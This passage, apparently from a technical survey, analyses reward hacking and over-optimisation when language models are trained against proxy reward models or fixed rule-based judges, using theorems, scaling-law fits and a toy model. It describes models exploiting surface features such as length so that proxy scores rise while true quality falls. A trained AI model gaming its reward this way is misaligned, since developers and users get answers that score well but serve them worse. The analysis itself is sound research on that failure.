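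This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, scoring 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is better for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the available policies include all the random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

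The reason is that an average reward is linear in the probabilities a policy assigns to answers. With three possible answers, every policy is a point in a triangle, and policies with equal average scores lie on parallel straight lines. The true reward has its own set of parallel lines. Unless the two sets coincide, they cross, and from any point inside the triangle, moving in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. Keeping only policies with nearly maximal scores doesn't help, because they still fill a small region where the lines cross. A language model is a probability distribution over answers, so the theorem implies that no imperfect proxy is safe for it.

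However, the definition covers what is possible, regardless of how likely it is. It is also symmetric, so it counts a pair as hackable if some strange policy has a low proxy score and a very high true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. For a heuristic judge, the theorem shows only that a harmful direction exists. Measurements are needed to find out how far training can go before it takes that direction.

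### Measuring the curve

Plotting quality against optimisation takes far more human judgements than researchers can usually afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as chosen, so the labels were as consistent as a heuristic judge's. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked how the gold score changed.

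The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength in DPO and reinforcement learning.) $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strong the decline is. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

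Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so these limits correspond to about 6 and 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, where it probably fails.

Larger proxies did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. All proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score.

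Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

The most awkward finding for developers is that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the medical rubric experiment, the penalty similarly limited both the gain in coverage and the harm.

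KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

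Gao and colleagues link these constants to the four kinds of failure. They think regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and extremal Goodhart explains most of the later decline. They expect causal Goodhart to look like the regressional kind. For example, if informative answers are both longer and better, a proxy may reward length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers of the same quality. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 series, so the warning applies to any use of the formulas now.

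### A toy model of a flawed judge

A small calculation reproduces the best-of-n curve and shows what makes it turn down. Give every answer a quality $Q$ and a surface feature $F$, such as its length compared with the usual length. Across the reference policy's answers, let both be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score $P$ and the true value $V$ are

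$$P = Q + cF, \qquad V = Q - 0.1F^2$$

The constant $c$ is the judge's weight on the feature. The true value includes a small penalty for unusually long or short answers.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{tP}$, where $t$ is one divided by the strength of the penalty. For normal variables, this simply moves the averages. The mean of $Q$ goes from 0 to $t$, the mean of $F$ goes from 0 to $ct$, and the spreads stay the same. The average of $F^2$ therefore rises from 1 to $1 + c^2t^2$, which gives

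$$\text{change in } V = t - 0.1c^2t^2, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{t^2(1+c^2)}{2}$$

The judge's score rises by $t(1+c^2)$ and never turns.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly before training | about 75% | about 65% |
| Largest gain in true value | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| KL at the largest gain | 25 nats | 3.9 nats |
| Rise in the judge's score by then | 10 | 6.25 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 100 nats | 15.6 nats |

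On the reference policy's answers, both judges rank pairs far more accurately than the length rule did on HH-RLHF. But the second judge puts twice as much weight on the feature as the first, which cuts the largest possible gain to a quarter and moves the peak from 25 nats to 3.9. Between 3.9 and 15.6 nats, the second judge's score doubles from 6.25 to 12.5 while the entire gain disappears.

Substituting $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ gives

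$$\text{change in } V = d\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c^2}} - \frac{0.2\,c^2}{1+c^2}\,d\right)$$

which is exactly the best-of-n formula. The first term in the brackets is $\alpha$, and the coefficient of $d$ is $\beta$. It may seem odd that the ideal policy for reinforcement learning follows the best-of-n curve. Real PPO runs don't move straight towards that ideal policy, and much of the KL they spend probably goes on changes that neither score registers.

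Without the $F^2$ term, true value $V$ rises by $t$ while the score rises by $t(1+c^2)$, so the irrelevant feature wastes effort but never lowers true value. With $c = 2$, one fifth of the rise in score reflects a rise in true value. This is regressional failure, and it agrees with a formula by Gao and colleagues, in which the share of a lead in score that reflects quality is the variance of the quality divided by the variance of the whole score.

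So the decline occurs only if a feature does harm in large amounts, and a test on ordinary answers may well miss that harm. Among the reference policy's answers, the $F^2$ term accounts for only about 2% of the variation in true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when optimising the measure too far is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that which case holds depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. In the toy model, $F^2$ takes extreme values much more often than $F$ does.

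The coefficient of 0.1 is arbitrary, so the numbers in the table aren't predictions for a real judge. Assuming independence is also a simplification, because if longer answers were better up to a point, the feature would bring a real gain before it did any harm.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy score to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would behave this way. In their 2024 experiments on Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score with a win rate, which measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones. For DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, the models usually did best after seeing only 25% of the data, and training on the rest made them worse.

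The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in $d$, the form they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as $d$ grows, but they aren't enough to determine which of the two formulas is right.

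Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer who monitors only these numbers could therefore train far past the point where the win rate peaks.

Smaller models relied more on length, and so did models of every size under a tighter limit on KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit learns the simplest features first. A length correction didn't remove the hump and may have made it worse, which implies the models were also exploiting something other than length.

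They also identify a weakness specific to this family of methods. DPO's loss depends only on the odds between the answers in a pair. In the deposit example, a policy could halve the probabilities of A, B and C and move the rest to a fourth, unscored answer without changing the loss. In a small test with a single preference pair, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data, while both answers in the pair became less likely. A heuristic judge could easily have scored those new answers, but offline DPO never sends new answers to the judge.

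### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, a policy gains nothing from moving further, because the data can't tell it where to go. A suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this limit.

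The toy model is consistent with the first part. With a perfect judge ($c = 0$) and no $F^2$ term, the gain is $\sqrt{2K}$, which equals the limit for $\sigma = 1$. It falls to $\sqrt{2K/5}$ when $c = 2$.

The second part means that data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on several dataset sizes from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small for a statistical test to separate them. The test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise.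 However, the experiment increased $M$ by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the benefit could come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons.

The theory doesn't explain over-optimisation. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the labels come from the gold reward, and the proxy is the best possible estimate of that reward given the labels. Any policy's expected proxy score then equals its expected gold reward, so optimising the proxy harder may stop improving the gold reward but can't reduce it on average. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget growing faster than $\log(pM)$ risks over-optimisation. The measured curves support this warning, but the theorem doesn't imply it. When a real proxy is optimised, the gold reward falls because the proxy is confidently wrong about unusual answers, which an ideal estimate wouldn't be.

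A heuristic judge violates the central assumption that labels come from the gold reward. A million labels from the deposit rule contain no more information about the legal deadline than a thousand do.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a result from economics to AI models. When an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, the employee shifts effort to those tasks. In the paper, an AI model divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the reward covers only some of them.

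Let $w_i$ be the true value of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, describes how far the reward drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims. The model behaves as if each dimension were worth

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

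Wang and Huang call the ratio $\tilde{w}_i/w_i$ the distortion index. It is lowest for the dimensions that the reward does not include, and they prove that those dimensions never get more effort than under the ideal allocation.

Suppose that structure and legal accuracy are equally valuable, that the reward covers only structure, and that every weight is 1 with $\lambda = 0.5$. The index is then 1 for structure and 0.5 for accuracy. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal is to split effort equally, but the model puts 80% into structure and 20% into accuracy. The result for the medical rubrics is consistent with this, since training on them made answers more complete but less accurate.

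Wang and Huang say no alignment researcher should deny their assumptions, but several don't suit heuristic judges. The first is the fixed budget, because a policy can write more, as the medical models did, and the extra material can add errors even if the model puts no less effort into accuracy.

The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension. Wang and Huang concede that effort can spill over to other dimensions, but argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it. Spillover can be large, though. For example, the reward that only counted tokens did about as well as a learned reward model.

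The model also assumes that the reward measures real quality on the dimensions it covers. But keyword coverage can reach its maximum without any gain in completeness, so the deposit rule can fail even on what it is meant to measure. The paper's example of excessive length fits the model poorly, because the proof gives every dimension a positive true value, and a developer who wants concise answers doesn't value extra length.

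The paper also counts dimensions in two ways. In the proof, a rule that checks keywords, structure and length covers three dimensions. But in reply to the objection that one reward model could judge everything at once, the paper says that any evaluator that outputs a single number covers only one. By the second count, the deposit rule and any rubric with a summed score each cover one dimension, so adding criteria could never improve coverage, even though the paper recommends adding them.

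Finally, the theorem compares the trained model with an ideal allocation of effort, whereas a developer wants to know whether training made the model worse. Quality can fall short of the ideal and still improve, as it did when researchers trained models on BLEU or on rubrics for creative writing. The paper reports no experiments. Its ranking of dimensions is a sensible list of what to check first but doesn't show that harm is inevitable.

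### Why a fixed rule is different

The measured curves describe proxies that learned from data. Gao and colleagues' proxies were wrong because they had seen too few comparisons or were too small to learn from them, and more data or more parameters reduced the error. A heuristic judge applies a fixed rule that wasn't learned from data, so it has no training error of this kind.

When a developer trains a reward model on a rule's labels, adding labels narrows the gap between the reward model and the rule, as in the measured curves, but not the gap between the rule and what people want. Gao and colleagues list the difference between labels and real human intent as the main limitation of their experiment, because their set-up treats the labelling model as the truth. Repeating the experiment with the deposit rule as the gold score would measure how closely a proxy copies the rule, including its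 lack of any penalty for false deadlines.

More labels can therefore make a reward model worse. The reward models of Hauptvogel and colleagues lost accuracy on HH-RLHF as rule-based labels diluted the human ones. In the toy model, a reward model with little data might learn a noisy version of the judge, while one with unlimited data would learn $c = 2$ exactly and still peak at 3.9 nats.

A standard remedy is to collect fresh human labels during training, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of answers the policy now writes. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same from round to round. The benefit comes from labels that correct the proxy's mistakes on new answers. This remedy also stops working when a fixed rule supplies the labels,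 because the rule would repeat its mistakes in every round.

Only the rule's author can improve the rule. In the toy model, the largest gain is $2.5/c^2$, so halving the weight on the surface feature quadruples that gain. Choosing a better weight requires evidence from outside the rule about what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes hacking to a simplified objective, strong optimisation, and a process in which the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. This last process requires an evaluator that changes, so with a hand-written rule it can happen only if the author keeps revising the rule in response to the policy's answers.

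One advantage of a fixed rule over a learned proxy is that its score usually has a maximum that the rule's author knows. As the penalty for drift weakens, the ideal policy under a direct reward concentrates on full-mark answers and then drifts no further. In the deposit example, B is the only such answer and starts with a probability of 10%, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. The ideal policy also keeps the reference policy's proportions among the full-mark answers. The author can therefore preview the end state before training by sampling answers from the reference policy and reading those that get full marks. The preview is only approximate for a real run, and it doesn't work for a rule without a maximum, such as one that adds a point for every list item.
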